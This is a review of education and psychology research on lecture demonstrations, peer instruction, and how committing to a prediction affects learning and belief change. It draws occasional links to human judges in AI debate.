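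Bernhard, Lindwall and colleagues adapted the ILD materials for engineering students at Linköping University's Norrköping campus in Sweden (*Helping students to make sense of formal physics through interactive lecture demonstrations*). They measured a gain of 37% on the FMCE, compared with 18% for an earlier group of Swedish students taught traditionally. They also cite an American course in which instructors other than the developers used ILDs and the gain was only 26%.

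| Course | Gain without ILDs | Gain with ILDs |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, reported by Sokoloff and Thornton | 8% | 74% |
| Tufts, reported by Sokoloff and Thornton | not given | up to 90% |
| Other adopters, reported by Sokoloff and Thornton | not given | 40–70% |
| Sydney, 1999–2001, with senior school physics | 13–16% | 31–50% |
| Sydney, 2007–2009, without senior school physics | no comparison group | 28–42% |
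| Norrköping, Bernhard and colleagues | 18% | 37% |
| An American course cited by Bernhard and colleagues | not given | 26% |

A class that starts with 20% on the FMCE, about where the developers' own students started, would finish at 34% with a gain of 18%, about 50% with a gain of 37%, and about 79% with a gain of 74%. When instructors other than the developers use ILDs, the gain is roughly double that of ordinary lectures or somewhat more, but most of the answers that were wrong at the start of the course are still wrong at the end.

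Bernhard and colleagues suspect that the quality of the class discussion explains much of the difference. They found it hard to get students talking in a Swedish lecture hall, and they think an instructor needs special training or long experience to reach the highest gains. Their lab courses, in which small groups of students used the sensors themselves, had gains of 48% and 61%, higher than their lectures. But those courses cost more because they need many sets of equipment and more staff.

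There is also some evidence that ILDs change what students believe as well as the answers they choose. SERC's *Why Use Interactive Lecture Demonstrations* describes a study by Redish and Hammer (2009) in which students marked both the answer a scientist would give and the answer that made most intuitive sense to them. After redesigned lab classes, which SERC includes among the evidence for ILDs, students more often gave the correct answer to both. Without the redesigned classes, they were more likely to know the scientist's answer but find the wrong one more sensible. A debate judge who finds the wrong answer more sensible might well vote for the wrong debater.

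### Peer instruction

At Harvard, Crouch and Mazur tracked ten years of introductory physics with the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), a multiple-choice test similar to the FMCE. In the calculus-based course, the gain was 0.25 in 1990, the last year of traditional lectures, and 0.49 in 1991, the first year of peer instruction. The class average in 1991 went from 71% to 85%, so the gain was about 14/29. The gain then rose almost every year and reached 0.74 in 1997.

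The 1990 class took no pretest, so Crouch and Mazur used the average pretest score for 1991 to 1994, which was 70%. This substitution matters little, because even if the 1990 class had started at 67%, the lowest average in any later year, its gain would have been 11/33, or 0.33, still far below the 1991 figure.

Five instructors taught the course over the seven years with data, so one gifted lecturer cannot explain the results. But the course also got a new textbook for part of the mechanics in 1995, and group work in the discussion sections and a new kind of reading assignment in 1996. The rise from 0.49 to 0.74 therefore reflects several reforms, and the jump between 1990 and 1991 is the better guide to the effect of peer instruction itself. A second course, which used only algebra, gives a rough check. Its gains were 0.65 in 1998 and 0.63 in 2000 with peer instruction, and 0.40 in 1999,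 when a different instructor taught it traditionally.

Students solved quantitative problems at least as well as before, even though lectures spent less time on them. Crouch and Mazur gave the 1985 final examination, which had only quantitative problems, to the 1991 class. The average score was 69%, compared with 63% in 1985.

None of these figures separates the effect of the vote from that of the discussion. Students might learn almost as much if they voted and then heard the instructor's explanation, without discussing the question in between. Crouch and Mazur report that in the autumn of 1997, students arrived at nearly half of their correct answers only after talking to neighbours, and changed from a right answer to a wrong one just 6% of the time. But this would also happen if the weaker students simply copied the stronger ones.

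Smith, Wood and colleagues tested that possibility with 350 students in an undergraduate genetics course at the University of Colorado in Boulder. According to Scheffer's *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al*, students voted on a question, discussed it and voted again, as usual, then answered a second question alone that tested the same concept in a different setting. Someone who had merely copied a neighbour's answer to the first question would have to guess at the second.

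Among students who got the first question wrong before the discussion and right after it, 77% answered the second correctly. To estimate roughly how many had copied their new answer, suppose that those who understood the concept all got the second question right and those who had copied guessed at random among its four options. If a share *s* understood, then *s* + 0.25(1 − *s*) = 0.77, so *s* is about 0.69. On these assumptions, about seven in ten had learned the idea and the rest had copied.

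Even among students who were wrong both times on the first question, 44% got the second one right, well above the 25% that guessing would give. Some groups also reached the correct answer although no member had known it at first. Smith and colleagues concluded that discussion produces real understanding, and that a group doesn't need an expert. But every student discussed the first question, so some of the improvement might come from thinking about the same concept for longer. Scheffer also points out that the result is for conceptual questions only, and is weak evidence about questions of fact, which a student can't work out by reasoning.

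This is probably the classroom result on argument without a demonstration that is most relevant to AI debate, because it measures a change of mind within minutes.

The most recent meta-analysis of peer instruction is less encouraging than the Harvard data. *Integrating Peer Instruction with Audience Response Systems* (2026), from the University of Santiago in Chile, combined 17 results from 14 publications into one estimate. All of them compared traditional teaching with peer instruction that used electronic voting. The paper measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The usual rule of thumb is that values above 0.8 are large and values below 0.2 are small.

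The average effect was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.69. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with peer instruction would do better than about 67% of students without it. The effect was 0.57 on tests of comprehension. On tests of transfer, which ask students to use what they know in new problems, it was 0.15 and not significant, though this came from only five results. Crouch and Mazur had been more optimistic about transfer. At the end of the semester, students in their algebra course did about as well on questions that put ConcepTest ideas in a new physical context as they had on the ConcepTests after discussion. But they acknowledged that other parts of the course had also helped.

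The effect was similar across subjects, at 0.41 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 0.47 in the social sciences and humanities. This result is useful for anyone who hopes to use the method on questions with nothing to demonstrate. But results varied widely between studies. The researchers calculate that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall between −0.63 and 1.51, so a teacher who introduces peer instruction should expect a benefit but could see no change, or even a loss.

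### Meta-analyses of POE

The reported gains for POE look much larger. *Effect of the Predict-Observe-Explain (POE) Strategy on Achievement in Science Education* (Koyunlu Ünlü, 2024) combined 35 studies with 2,840 students, from preschool to university. The average effect was *g* = 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.19). On the same bell-curve assumption, the average student taught with POE would do better than about 84% of students in the comparison classes.

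Another recent meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education*, gives a similar average effect of 1.10 across 218 studies with 18,051 students. It covers a wider group of methods, including cognitive conflict, in which the teacher confronts students with evidence against their own ideas, as POE often does.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the Harvard experiment, where predicting raised correct explanations by six points over watching. One reason for the difference is that many POE studies compare a whole teaching unit with ordinary lessons, so the two groups differ in much more than whether students predict. In one of the studies that Koyunlu Ünlü includes, on static electricity, both groups of primary school pupils did experiments, but only the POE group used interactive animations. That study's effect of 0.97 therefore reflects the animations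 and predictions together.

The results also vary as much as those of the peer instruction studies. The effects range from 0.14 to 2.41, and Koyunlu Ünlü estimates that about 85% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average therefore gives a teacher little idea of what to expect in a particular class.

All 39 comparisons in the analysis favour POE, which is a little suspicious because even a method that works well should sometimes fail in a small class. The most likely explanation is that researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. Koyunlu Ünlü ran several standard checks for this and found no sign of it. One check, which estimates the missing studies and adds them back, raised the average effect slightly, to 1.05. But the search covered only open-access work in English and Turkish, and the analysis excluded 19 otherwise suitable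 studies that did not report enough data to calculate an effect. The checks cannot correct for studies that nobody wrote up, particularly if the published ones share the same flaws.

The meta-analysis is good evidence that classes with POE usually do better than classes without it, but it doesn't reliably show how much the prediction itself helps. The Harvard experiment is a better guide to that, despite its small sample, because its observe and predict conditions used the same demonstrations and explanations and differed only in the two minutes spent predicting.

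### When students predict and learn nothing measurable

Some lessons contain all three steps of POE and still have no measurable effect. *Seeing the real world* (Smith and Holmes, 2017) discusses verification labs, in which students confirm physics that the lecturer has already taught. Students calculate an expected result, carry out the experiment, and explain any difference between the two. Researchers found no measurable gain in students' knowledge of physics from these labs, although the labs look much like the lecture demonstrations that do work.

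Smith and Holmes think the most important difference may be where the prediction comes from. In a lecture demonstration, students predict from intuition, experience or whatever else they have. In a verification lab, they usually put numbers into an equation from the lecture or the lab manual. With the fan cart, for example, a student in a lab would work out the acceleration from *F* = *ma* and check it against the sensor reading. A student who believes that a steady push produces a steady speed can do all this without writing that belief down, so the result doesn't contradict anything she has committed to. A debater who had the judge calculate an expected result from the debater's own formula would have the same problem.

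The second difference is mental effort. Students in a lab have to deal with equipment, noisy data, a notebook and their lab partners at the same time as the physics. In a lecture demonstration the instructor handles most of these, which leaves students free to compare the prediction with the result. Sokoloff and Thornton also hide distracting parts of the apparatus.

The third is whether students produce any ideas of their own. Following instructions for handling equipment keeps them busy but doesn't require them to come up with an explanation or defend one. Smith and Holmes note that the difference in learning between demonstrations with a simple prediction and full ILDs is small and perhaps not significant, and suggest that even in discussion, some students contribute no reasoning.

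These explanations are plausible, but Smith and Holmes present them as ideas for others to test. They know of no study that has measured students' mental load in physics labs or demonstrations. Another difference is that teaching assistants usually run the labs, while faculty usually present the demonstrations. Students in a verification lab also make their predictions after the lecture on the topic, but a demonstration can come before the lecture, so the timing of the prediction might matter as much as its source.

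## Why does committing to a prediction help?

Students who predict the outcome of a demonstration seem to learn more than those who only watch it, yet students in verification labs also make predictions and learn nothing measurable. Psychologists have suggested several ways that making a prediction could affect learning. The bowling pin demonstration illustrates how they differ. Suppose a student predicts that the putty ball will knock the pin over, and then sees the rubber ball do it.

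To choose between the balls, she has to recall what she knows about collisions, which may give the result something to connect to in her memory. Choosing may also make her more curious about whether she was right. The result then surprises her, which may draw her attention to it. She also has a record of her mistake, without which she could easily persuade herself that she had expected the rubber ball to win. This is **hindsight bias**, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one knew it all along.

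Each explanation implies a different result. If the benefit comes from retrieval, any task that makes the student think about collisions should work about as well as predicting, even one that comes after the demonstration. If it comes from curiosity, she should learn more from predicting, whether her prediction is right or wrong. Surprise should help mainly when she is wrong, and a record of her prediction mainly when she can remember it or look it up.

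### Changing only the order of the steps

An experiment that compares predicting with watching cannot separate these explanations, because students who predict also spend longer thinking about the question. Garvin Brod, a psychologist in Frankfurt, and his colleagues instead compare prediction with **postdiction**, in which participants see the outcome first and then say what they would have predicted. The two conditions differ only in the order of the steps. Both use the same material, answer scale and total time, and both require participants to think about what they expected.

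In *When generating a prediction boosts learning*, Brod, Hasselhorn and Bunge (2018) compared prediction with postdiction in 36 university students, each of whom worked in both conditions. In the first task, students saw the flags of two European countries, judged which country had more people, and then saw the actual populations. In the postdiction condition, they saw the populations before judging. Students ranked the twelve countries by population before and after 40 such pairs. The average country went from 2.33 places out of position to 0.90 with prediction, and from 2.12 to 1.11 with postdiction. The improvement was significantly larger with prediction, at about 1.4 places compared with 1.0 (p = 0.01). This was despite students seeing the populations for longer in the postdiction condition (7.75 seconds compared with 3.5), which gave them more time to memorise the answers.

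The second task used real results from Germany's top football division. Students predicted or postdicted the results of 30 matches in each condition and soon afterwards tried to recall them. They remembered equally well in both conditions overall, but predicting improved their memory for results that contradicted their expectations and made no significant difference for results that matched them. Surprise explains this pattern better than curiosity does, since curiosity about the score should improve memory for both kinds of result.

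Brod and his colleagues also measured surprise by recording students' pupils with a camera as the populations appeared. Pupils widen briefly when something unexpected happens, because the brain releases norepinephrine, a chemical that raises alertness. Unexpected populations widened students' pupils more than expected ones did, but only when students had predicted first. Students with a larger surprise response after predicting also tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.34). That analysis included only 33 students, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 0.6.

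### How much do retrieval and curiosity contribute?

Retrieval alone cannot explain the advantage of predicting over postdiction in these experiments, because postdiction also makes people think about what they know. Retrieval probably explains part of the benefit of predicting over simply reading an answer. *Predicting as a learning strategy* (Brod, 2021) describes an experiment by Cyr and Anderson in which English speakers guessed the meaning of Spanish words that look like English ones. *Carrera* means "degree", so the guess "career" is wrong but close. *Carpeta* means "folder", so the guess "carpet" is wrong and unrelated. Compared with studying the translation, guessing improved memory only when the wrong guess was close in meaning, as one would expect if the guess later helps people recall the right answer.

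Zawadzka and Hanczakowski found a benefit that retrieval does not easily explain. They used cue words with two meanings, such as "ball", so participants often predicted an answer that fit the wrong meaning. On a later test with a different cue, participants remembered the right answers better if they had predicted first, even when their predictions had been far off. Brod takes this as a sign that predicting also changes how people process the right answer.

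There is less evidence that predicting helps by making people curious. *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning* (Brod and Breitwieser, 2019) studied how people learn numerical facts, such as how many birds out of ten are migratory. Participants either predicted the number or named an example, such as a wild goose, before seeing the answer. They were more curious when they predicted, and they remembered facts better when they were curious about them. But they remembered about as many facts after naming examples as after predicting. When they predicted, their pupils were wider while they waited for answers they were curious about, but not once the answers appeared. Brod concludes that curiosity may strengthen the memory of the prediction, which is usually wrong, as much as the memory of the answer.

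The benefit of predicting may depend on age. Breitwieser and Brod (2021), in *Cognitive Prerequisites for Generative Learning*, compared making predictions with naming examples in 25 children aged 9 to 11 and 25 university students. The children remembered more facts after predicting, but the students did equally well with both. Learners also name an example before they see the answer, so adults may benefit from any task that gets them thinking about a question in advance. The adult results are more relevant to AI debate than the children's, because the judges would normally be adults.

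### Heavy spheres and children's pupils

The best evidence on misconceptions comes from children, many of whom believe that a heavier object displaces more water. An object held fully under water displaces its own volume, whatever its weight. A lead ball 4 centimetres across weighs about 380 grams and displaces 34 cubic centimetres of water, while a polystyrene ball 6 centimetres across weighs a few grams and displaces 113.

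In *Tackling Scientific Misconceptions*, Theobald and Brod (2021) tested 94 children aged six to nine at a natural history museum in Germany. Each child watched a short film of someone pushing a sphere under water, then took a pretest of eight questions about pairs of spheres made of polystyrene, wood or lead, in three sizes. The misconception gave the right answer for some pairs, because the heavier sphere was also the larger, and the wrong answer for others.

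The children then worked through 34 pairs of spheres on a computer. Theobald and Brod randomly assigned 48 of them to predict, before seeing the answer, which sphere would displace more water, and 46 to say after seeing it which one they would have chosen. In 16 of the pairs, weight was misleading. Finally, the children took a posttest with the same pairs as the pretest, and a transfer test in which they compared cubes and marked how high the water in a glass would rise. The whole session took about half an hour.

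Theobald and Brod excluded eight children who showed no misconception in the pretest and six whose later scores were implausibly low, which left 80 for the main analysis. Including the six did not change the main results. The pretest and posttest scores in the table cover only the pairs in which weight was misleading.

| Test | Predicted first | Postdicted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretest | 33% | 36% |
| Posttest | 97% | 87% |
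| Transfer test, all questions | 86% | 74% |
| Transfer test, cubes | 89% | 72% |
| Transfer test, water levels | 83% | 76% |

The overall difference on the transfer test had an effect size of *d* = 0.56, on the same scale as Hedges' *g*. The difference on the water levels was not significant by itself.

The children who postdicted also closed 80% of the gap between their pretest score and a perfect one, compared with 96% for those who predicted. Most of the learning therefore did not depend on making a prediction. This may be because the rule was simple and the computer showed the right answer 34 times. Theobald and Brod deliberately chose a simple misconception that they could hope to correct in one session. They point out that the results might differ for harder topics such as buoyancy, where weight and size both matter.

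There was also no delayed test. Theobald and Brod think the benefit would probably fade without practice, because old misconceptions tend to survive alongside the correct idea. The lack of a delayed test matters more for teaching than for debate, where the judge decides straight away.

As with the university students, the children's pupils widened more at unexpected results than at expected ones only if the children had predicted first. Theobald and Brod also found that when a child wrongly predicted a pair in which weight was misleading, she was more likely to get the next such pair right if her pupils had widened more. This compares each child with herself, so it can't simply reflect excitable children being better learners. After a correct prediction, a larger response tended, if anything, to go with a worse answer on the next misleading pair.

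But the children who predicted made few mistakes once the computer task was under way, so this finding comes from only 34 children, who each saw about three surprising results. Theobald and Brod also could not control surprise directly. They changed the order of the steps, which changed how surprised the children were but may also have changed something else that helped them learn.

### What a wider pupil might mean

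Pupils might widen because an event was improbable, or because it changed what the child believed. Colantonio, Bascandziev and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing the Error in My "Bayes"*, compared these possibilities in a water displacement task. They measured improbability by Shannon information,

−log *p*(*d*),

where *p*(*d*) is the probability of the outcome *d* according to the child's beliefs. They measured the change in belief by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

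Σ *p*(*h*|*d*) log [*p*(*h*|*d*) / *p*(*h*)],

which runs over every hypothesis *h* that the child is considering and compares its probability after the outcome, *p*(*h*|*d*), with its probability before, *p*(*h*).

For example, suppose a child is 80% sure that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces and gives a 20% chance to size. She then sees the large polystyrene ball displace more water than the small lead one. Say this outcome is certain if size matters and has a 10% chance if weight does, perhaps because she might have misread the pictures. Then *p*(*d*) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, and the Shannon information is 1.84 bits. Her belief in size rises from 20% to 0.2/0.28, or 71%, and the divergence is 0.89 bits. If the glass cracked instead, an accident equally unlikely under either hypothesis, the Shannon information would be large, but the divergence would be zero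 because she would have learned nothing about weight or size.

Colantonio and colleagues found that children's pupil responses correlated with the divergence only among those who predicted before seeing the outcome. They found no correlation with Shannon information in either condition. This suggests that the surprise that follows a failed prediction has more to do with changing one's mind than with noticing something odd. However, the researchers could not observe belief change directly and estimated it with a mathematical model of each child.

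### Unexpected answers and hindsight

Brod, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, looked more closely at how memory depends on the size of the error. Their first experiment had usable data from 23 school pupils aged 10 to 14. The pupils predicted or postdicted the missing number in 90 facts of the form "? out of 10 animal species are insects", and after each block of 45 they tried to recall the correct numbers.

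After postdictions, pupils remembered an answer less well the more it differed from what they said they would have expected. After predictions, the relationship was U-shaped. Pupils remembered best the answers they had predicted almost exactly and those they had got badly wrong. In the fitted curve, memory was worst for predictions about three points off.

A second experiment with 28 university students, who made predictions for all 90 facts, found the same U-shape. It was more pronounced when students were confident in their predictions. When a prediction was six or more points off, students were more likely to remember the answer if their pupils had widened more. Pupil size had not predicted memory in the first experiment, possibly because each participant had made only 45 predictions. Brod and colleagues tested this by analysing 1,000 random halves of the second experiment's data. The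 effect was significant in only 260, so a study of that size would usually miss it.

A U-shape could help explain why small corrections make so little impression. Someone who guesses that three in ten animal species are insects, and learns that the figure is six, may barely notice the mistake. A good demonstration might therefore be one in which the misconception leads to a badly wrong prediction. The pin demonstration works well because the wrongly chosen ball visibly fails to knock the pin over.

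The first experiment also measured hindsight bias. The pupils' predictions were off by 2.36 points on average, but their postdictions were off by only 1.63. The experimenters varied which facts went into which condition, so the pupils' real expectations should have been about equally accurate in both. Seeing the answer first seems to have pulled their reported expectations almost a third of the way towards it.

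This shows that people misjudge what they would have expected, but not that they learn less because of it. Brod and colleagues mention a study by Bein, Plotkin and Davachi that provides some indirect support for that link. Participants remembered unexpected outcomes better only when they also remembered what they had predicted. If this holds in the classroom, a worksheet with the prediction on it, like the one for the plank on two scales, should help students who would otherwise forget what they had predicted.

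A written prediction can also help a judge. A judge who has only seen the rubber ball win might think that both debaters' accounts of the collision fit the result. If he wrote down beforehand that the putty ball should win according to the dishonest debater's account, he will find it harder to overlook that the account has failed.

### Hypercorrection

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that people were more likely to correct their mistakes on trivia questions when they had been confident in their wrong answers. As Brod describes the experiment, participants answered each question, rated their confidence and saw the right answer, then took a retest five minutes later. Psychologists call this effect **hypercorrection**. It is surprising because we might expect people to be slowest to give up the mistakes they are most confident about.

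Butterfield and Metcalfe suggested that people are more surprised to be wrong when they were confident, and that the surprise helps them remember the correct answer. Later experiments support this. Fazio and Marsh found that after a confident mistake, people also remembered irrelevant details better, such as the colour of the text showing the right answer, apparently because they had been paying closer attention. Butterfield and Mangels recorded electrical activity in the brain and found that people were more likely to remember an answer later if their brain activity showed signs of surprise when it appeared.

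Hypercorrection alone does not show that predicting causes the improvement. Every participant in these experiments answered before seeing the correction, so there was no comparison group. Brod points out that the same effect might appear if people stated their belief, and their confidence in it, after seeing the right answer.

The experimenters also did not decide who would be confident about which question. Somebody who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia probably knows more about Australia than somebody who guesses, and may find Canberra easier to remember for that reason alone. A better test would combine confidence ratings with a postdiction condition. Of the two trivia experiments by Brod, Greve and colleagues, one had only the confidence ratings and the other had only the postdiction condition.

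Correcting a wrong prediction in physics also takes more than correcting a wrong trivia answer. Someone who misnames the capital of Australia only has to replace one name with another, but someone who is wrong about the pin also needs to see why a ball that bounces back delivers more momentum. Brod limits his review to facts and definitions and excludes complex conceptual change.

### Surprise without a benefit

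In some experiments, surprise did not help people learn. Brod, Breitwieser and colleagues (2020), in *Being proven wrong elicits learning in children*, found that children's pupils widened when their predictions failed, but children whose pupils widened more did not revise their beliefs more. In a second experiment, only children with better inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a first response, learned from outcomes they had predicted wrongly, perhaps because a child has to suppress her own answer before she can replace it. The same research also found that children remembered unexpected outcomes better after postdictions, in which they judged their expectations after seeing the outcome, than after making no judgement. Thinking about one's expectations therefore seems to help somewhat even after the event.

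A study of word learning also found a negative result. Gambi, Lelonkiewicz and Crepaldi (2024), in *Do Children (and Adults) Benefit From a Prediction Error Boost*, tested 107 Italian children aged 5 to 10 and 126 adults. Participants heard a sentence ending in an invented word, such as "Now, Peppa will eat the…", while looking at a picture of an unfamiliar fruit and a picture of either an apple or a car. With the apple on the screen, listeners strongly expect to hear "apple", so the invented word should surprise them more than it does with the car. If bigger surprises produce more learning, they should also be more likely to remember that the new word belongs to the unfamiliar fruit.

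Gambi and colleagues found little evidence of this in the children. They didn't find it in the adults either, although an earlier experiment with English speakers had. They suggest that adults may use different strategies to memorise the words, and suspect that children's memory for single events is still developing.

This experiment weakens the claim that bigger surprises always produce more learning. We can learn less from it about commitment, because participants didn't have to say what they expected. The sentence created their expectation, and they could drop it without admitting a mistake. The task also required them to learn a new word and did not test whether they would give up a false belief.

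### Is commitment the active ingredient?

So far, the experiments show that stating an expectation before the outcome helps more than stating it afterwards, but not that the expectation has to be definite, recorded or visible to other people. A person might get much of the benefit by silently thinking about what will happen, or by reading a description of the common mistake. Theobald and Brod mention a study of refutation texts, which state a misconception for the reader before explaining the accepted view. Eighth-graders who read one were more likely to give up the misconception than those who read only the accepted explanation. Theobald and Brod suggest testing whether such texts work by increasing surprise.

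The most direct test comes from peer instruction, where a teacher can simply leave out the first vote. Lasry, Charles and Whittaker (2016), in *Effective variations of peer instruction*, compared three versions of the method with ordinary lectures, using 108 students in total. Charles, Lasry and colleagues (2009), in *Technology Supported Collaboration and Learning*, describe the classes, which were in introductory physics at two colleges in Quebec:

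| Class | Students | First vote | Discussion | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual peer instruction | 24 | Individual | Yes | Individual |
| With consensus | 30 | Individual | Yes | Group |
| No first vote | 32 | None | Yes | Group |
| Lectures | 22 | None | No | None |

The class with consensus and the class with no first vote differed only in whether students committed to an answer before the discussion. If commitment were essential, the students who skipped it should have learned less.

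Students who skipped the first vote did not do detectably worse. All three peer instruction classes beat the lecture class on conceptual learning and on traditional problems. The only difference Lasry, Charles and Whittaker found among the three was that students who did not have to reach a consensus came to hold views about physics less like those of experts. The researchers recommend that teachers always include discussion and consider asking for a consensus, but they make no such recommendation about the first vote.

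This is evidence against the idea that commitment is indispensable, but only weak evidence against a moderate benefit. With about 31 students in each class, an effect as large as the one Theobald and Brod found would reach significance only about six times in ten. The researchers also compared existing classes with different teachers, and took the data on the lecture class from an earlier study. Students who go straight into a discussion also have to tell their neighbours what they think, so they may commit to an answer aloud without pressing a button.

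Voting on an answer is not enough to correct it if it is wrong. In *When Talking Is Better Than Staying Quiet*, Lasry, Charles and colleagues (2009) asked 86 students nine questions about motion, such as the acceleration of a ball at the top of its flight. Everyone voted twice on each question, without learning the right answer or seeing how others had voted. Students who watched cartoons between the votes improved by 3.4 percentage points, those who thought about the question alone by 9.7, and those who discussed it with a neighbour by 21.0. Because everyone voted first, the experiment does not show whether the first vote helped. It does show that students who had committed to an answer needed something more before many of them improved, and that discussing the question with another student helped most.

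Commitment might also make it harder for an argument to change someone's mind, since Tullis and Goldstone (2020) found that students in peer instruction were hesitant to switch from their first answer.

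## When does a failed prediction leave the old belief standing?

A student can predict that the putty ball will knock the pin over, see the rubber ball do it instead, and still hold her old belief. She may have misperceived the result, or seen it correctly and explained it away. She may also have clung to her prediction because it was hers, in which case asking her to predict did harm.

### Seeing the wrong result

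A demonstration can only correct students who see what happened. In *Role of physics lecture demonstrations in conceptual learning*, Miller, Lasry and colleagues (2013) checked whether students in introductory physics courses at two large universities do. They first measured what students already knew about the physics. Students then predicted the outcomes of lecture demonstrations and reported what they had seen, right after the demonstration and again several weeks later.

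Roughly one in five of the students' observations contradicted the actual outcome of the demonstration. Students who already understood the concept were more likely to observe the outcome correctly and to remember it correctly, so the students who most needed the demonstrations were the most likely to get the outcome wrong. Learning the concept also depended on observing correctly, and a student who thinks a failed prediction came true has no reason to revise the belief behind it.

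Predicting reduced these errors. Students who predicted were roughly 20% more likely to observe correctly, whether their predictions were right or wrong. For example, if 73 in 100 students who only watched reported the true outcome, about 87 in 100 of those who predicted would do so. One likely reason is that students who have made a prediction know what to look for. Someone who has just guessed which of two stones will land first knows to listen for one impact or two.

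The comparison would be misleading if the students who made predictions were also more attentive. But attentive students should also predict correctly more often, and the benefit did not depend on whether the prediction was correct. The result is therefore evidence against the worry that stating a wrong prediction makes people see what they predicted. A wrong belief can distort what a student sees, but writing it down first seems to reduce the distortion.

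The distortion is worst when the event is hard to make out. In *Are Intuitions and Embodied Experiences for Regaining Balance Aligned?*, Mestre, Morphew and colleagues ask their audience to imagine standing behind a person on a balance beam who starts to fall to the right, and to say which way the person should swing their arms. The arms should rotate in the same direction as the fall, because the rest of the body then turns the other way, but it is tempting to answer that they should swing to the left, away from the fall.

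*Seeing and Doing Are Not Believing* (Morphew, Kuo and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments that used balancing to study how wrong expectations affect observation. When what people saw was ambiguous, they could attend to whatever fitted their beliefs and discount the rest. This bias shrank as the researchers removed the ambiguity. The last two experiments tested people's memories of their own balancing, where the pattern did not necessarily hold.

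This suggests that some classroom demonstrations are easier to misperceive than others. Two stones that land together make sounds a few milliseconds apart at most, and a student who expects the larger one to land first may well hear it do so. It is harder to misperceive whether a pin falls or stays up. In an interactive lecture demonstration, the graph is also harder to misread than the motion of the cart.

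### Explaining the result away

A student can observe a result correctly and still keep the old belief. Chinn and Malhotra (2002), who studied how children respond to evidence against their beliefs, separate observing a result from interpreting it, generalising from it and retaining it. A child can fail at any of these. For example, a child who believes that heavier objects displace more water might see a light ball displace more than a heavy one, but misinterpret the result by deciding that something is odd about that ball. Another child might accept that size matters for balls but fail to generalise, and go back to weight when she compares cubes.

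Masnick, Klahr and Knowles, citing Chinn and Malhotra among others, write that contradiction alone often fails to change a belief, in adults as well as children. One reason may be that people need another theory to replace the old one. Without one, a student can admit that her prediction failed and still have no better way to think about the next case. Even at Harvard, students who had predicted first explained the demonstration correctly in only 30% of answers.

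The verification labs that produced no measurable gain in knowledge show how students can explain a result without reconsidering their beliefs. These labs often ask students to explain how their data verify the concept, or why their results were not as expected. A student who calculated that the fan cart should accelerate at 0.2 metres per second squared, and then measured 0.18, will probably write that friction slowed it. That may well be true, but if she believes that a steady push gives a steady speed, her explanation doesn't challenge that belief.

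Smith and Holmes compare these labs with lecture demonstrations using a scale that Michelene Chi and her colleagues developed for classroom activities. On this scale, students learn least when they only listen, and more when they do something physical, such as highlighting a text or handling equipment. They learn still more when they produce an idea that is new to them, and most when they build on a partner's ideas. Smith and Holmes place demonstrations with predictions near the top of the scale. Verification labs are supposed to be there too, since students work in groups and write explanations, but the written instructions usually spell out how the apparatus relates to the equations, which leaves students little to work out.

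They also point out that demonstrations and labs reward different behaviour. In a demonstration, a wrong prediction is fine as long as the student can make sense of it afterwards. In a lab, students may be trying mainly to carry out the procedure correctly, so an unexpected result can look to them like a mistake in their work. This may be why they explain such results away.

Smith and Holmes add that motivation, values and beliefs complicate the process even in a good demonstration. One such motive is wanting to stand by what one has said.

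### Standing by one's answer

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard measured the strength of this motive in 101 psychology students at New York University. They used a task from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which each student had to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. Each student completed 18 trials with the lines in view and 18 from memory. The answers were obvious, but on 12 trials in each set, three other participants who were working for the experimenters all gave the same wrong answer first. Each student therefore had 24 chances to follow them.

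Some students sat face to face with the rest of the group and announced their answers. Others sat behind partitions, pressed buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed the group's choices. In some versions, students also wrote down their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, either on an unsigned sheet they later threw away or on a signed sheet they handed in. The table gives the average number of times, out of 24, that a student made the same kind of error as the group.

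| Situation | Wrote nothing | Unsigned sheet | Signed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |

Writing the answer down cut the errors by about two thirds or more. Signing the sheet made no further difference, which is surprising if people stick to their answers to look consistent. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students treated even the unsigned sheet as a public statement. In another version, students wrote each judgement on a Magic Pad, a toy that clears when the user lifts its plastic cover, and erased it after the trial. The experimenters made it clear that nobody else would know what they had written. These students made fewer errors than those who wrote nothing, but significantly more than those who signed.

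The Magic Pad was more private than the paper sheet and left no record, so the experiment can't show which difference weakened the commitment. This matters because a lasting record makes a failed prediction hard to deny, but it may also make the person keener to defend that prediction.

In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, commitment helped students keep their correct answers, because their own judgements were nearly always right and the group was wrong. The same commitment would have kept a student in error if she had been wrong and the group right. The students were also challenged only by other people's opinions, and never got to measure the lines.

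### Evidence that arrives after a choice

Later experiments gave people new evidence instead of other people's opinions. *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information* (Bronfman et al., 2015) used sequences of numbers in one experiment and simple visual signals in another. Making a choice partway through made people's estimates of the numbers' average less accurate, and in the visual task it made them less likely to revise their decisions.

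Choosing an option might give it a fixed bonus, or it might make the person less sensitive to later evidence. Bronfman et al. compared mathematical models of both and found that the data fitted a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a judge keeps a running score, positive for the putty ball and negative for the rubber ball, and announces that she has chosen the putty ball when the score is +2. New evidence worth −3 would normally take her to −1 and change her mind. If choosing has cut her sensitivity to 60%, the evidence counts for only −1.8, and she stays with the putty ball at +0.2. Evidence worth −10 would count for −6 and would still change her mind.

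*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* replicated the loss of sensitivity in a task with numbers and extended it to a perceptual task. People who had made a choice gave less weight to the second batch of evidence than people who had not. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, found that the loss is uneven, because people make better use of new evidence when it agrees with their first choice.

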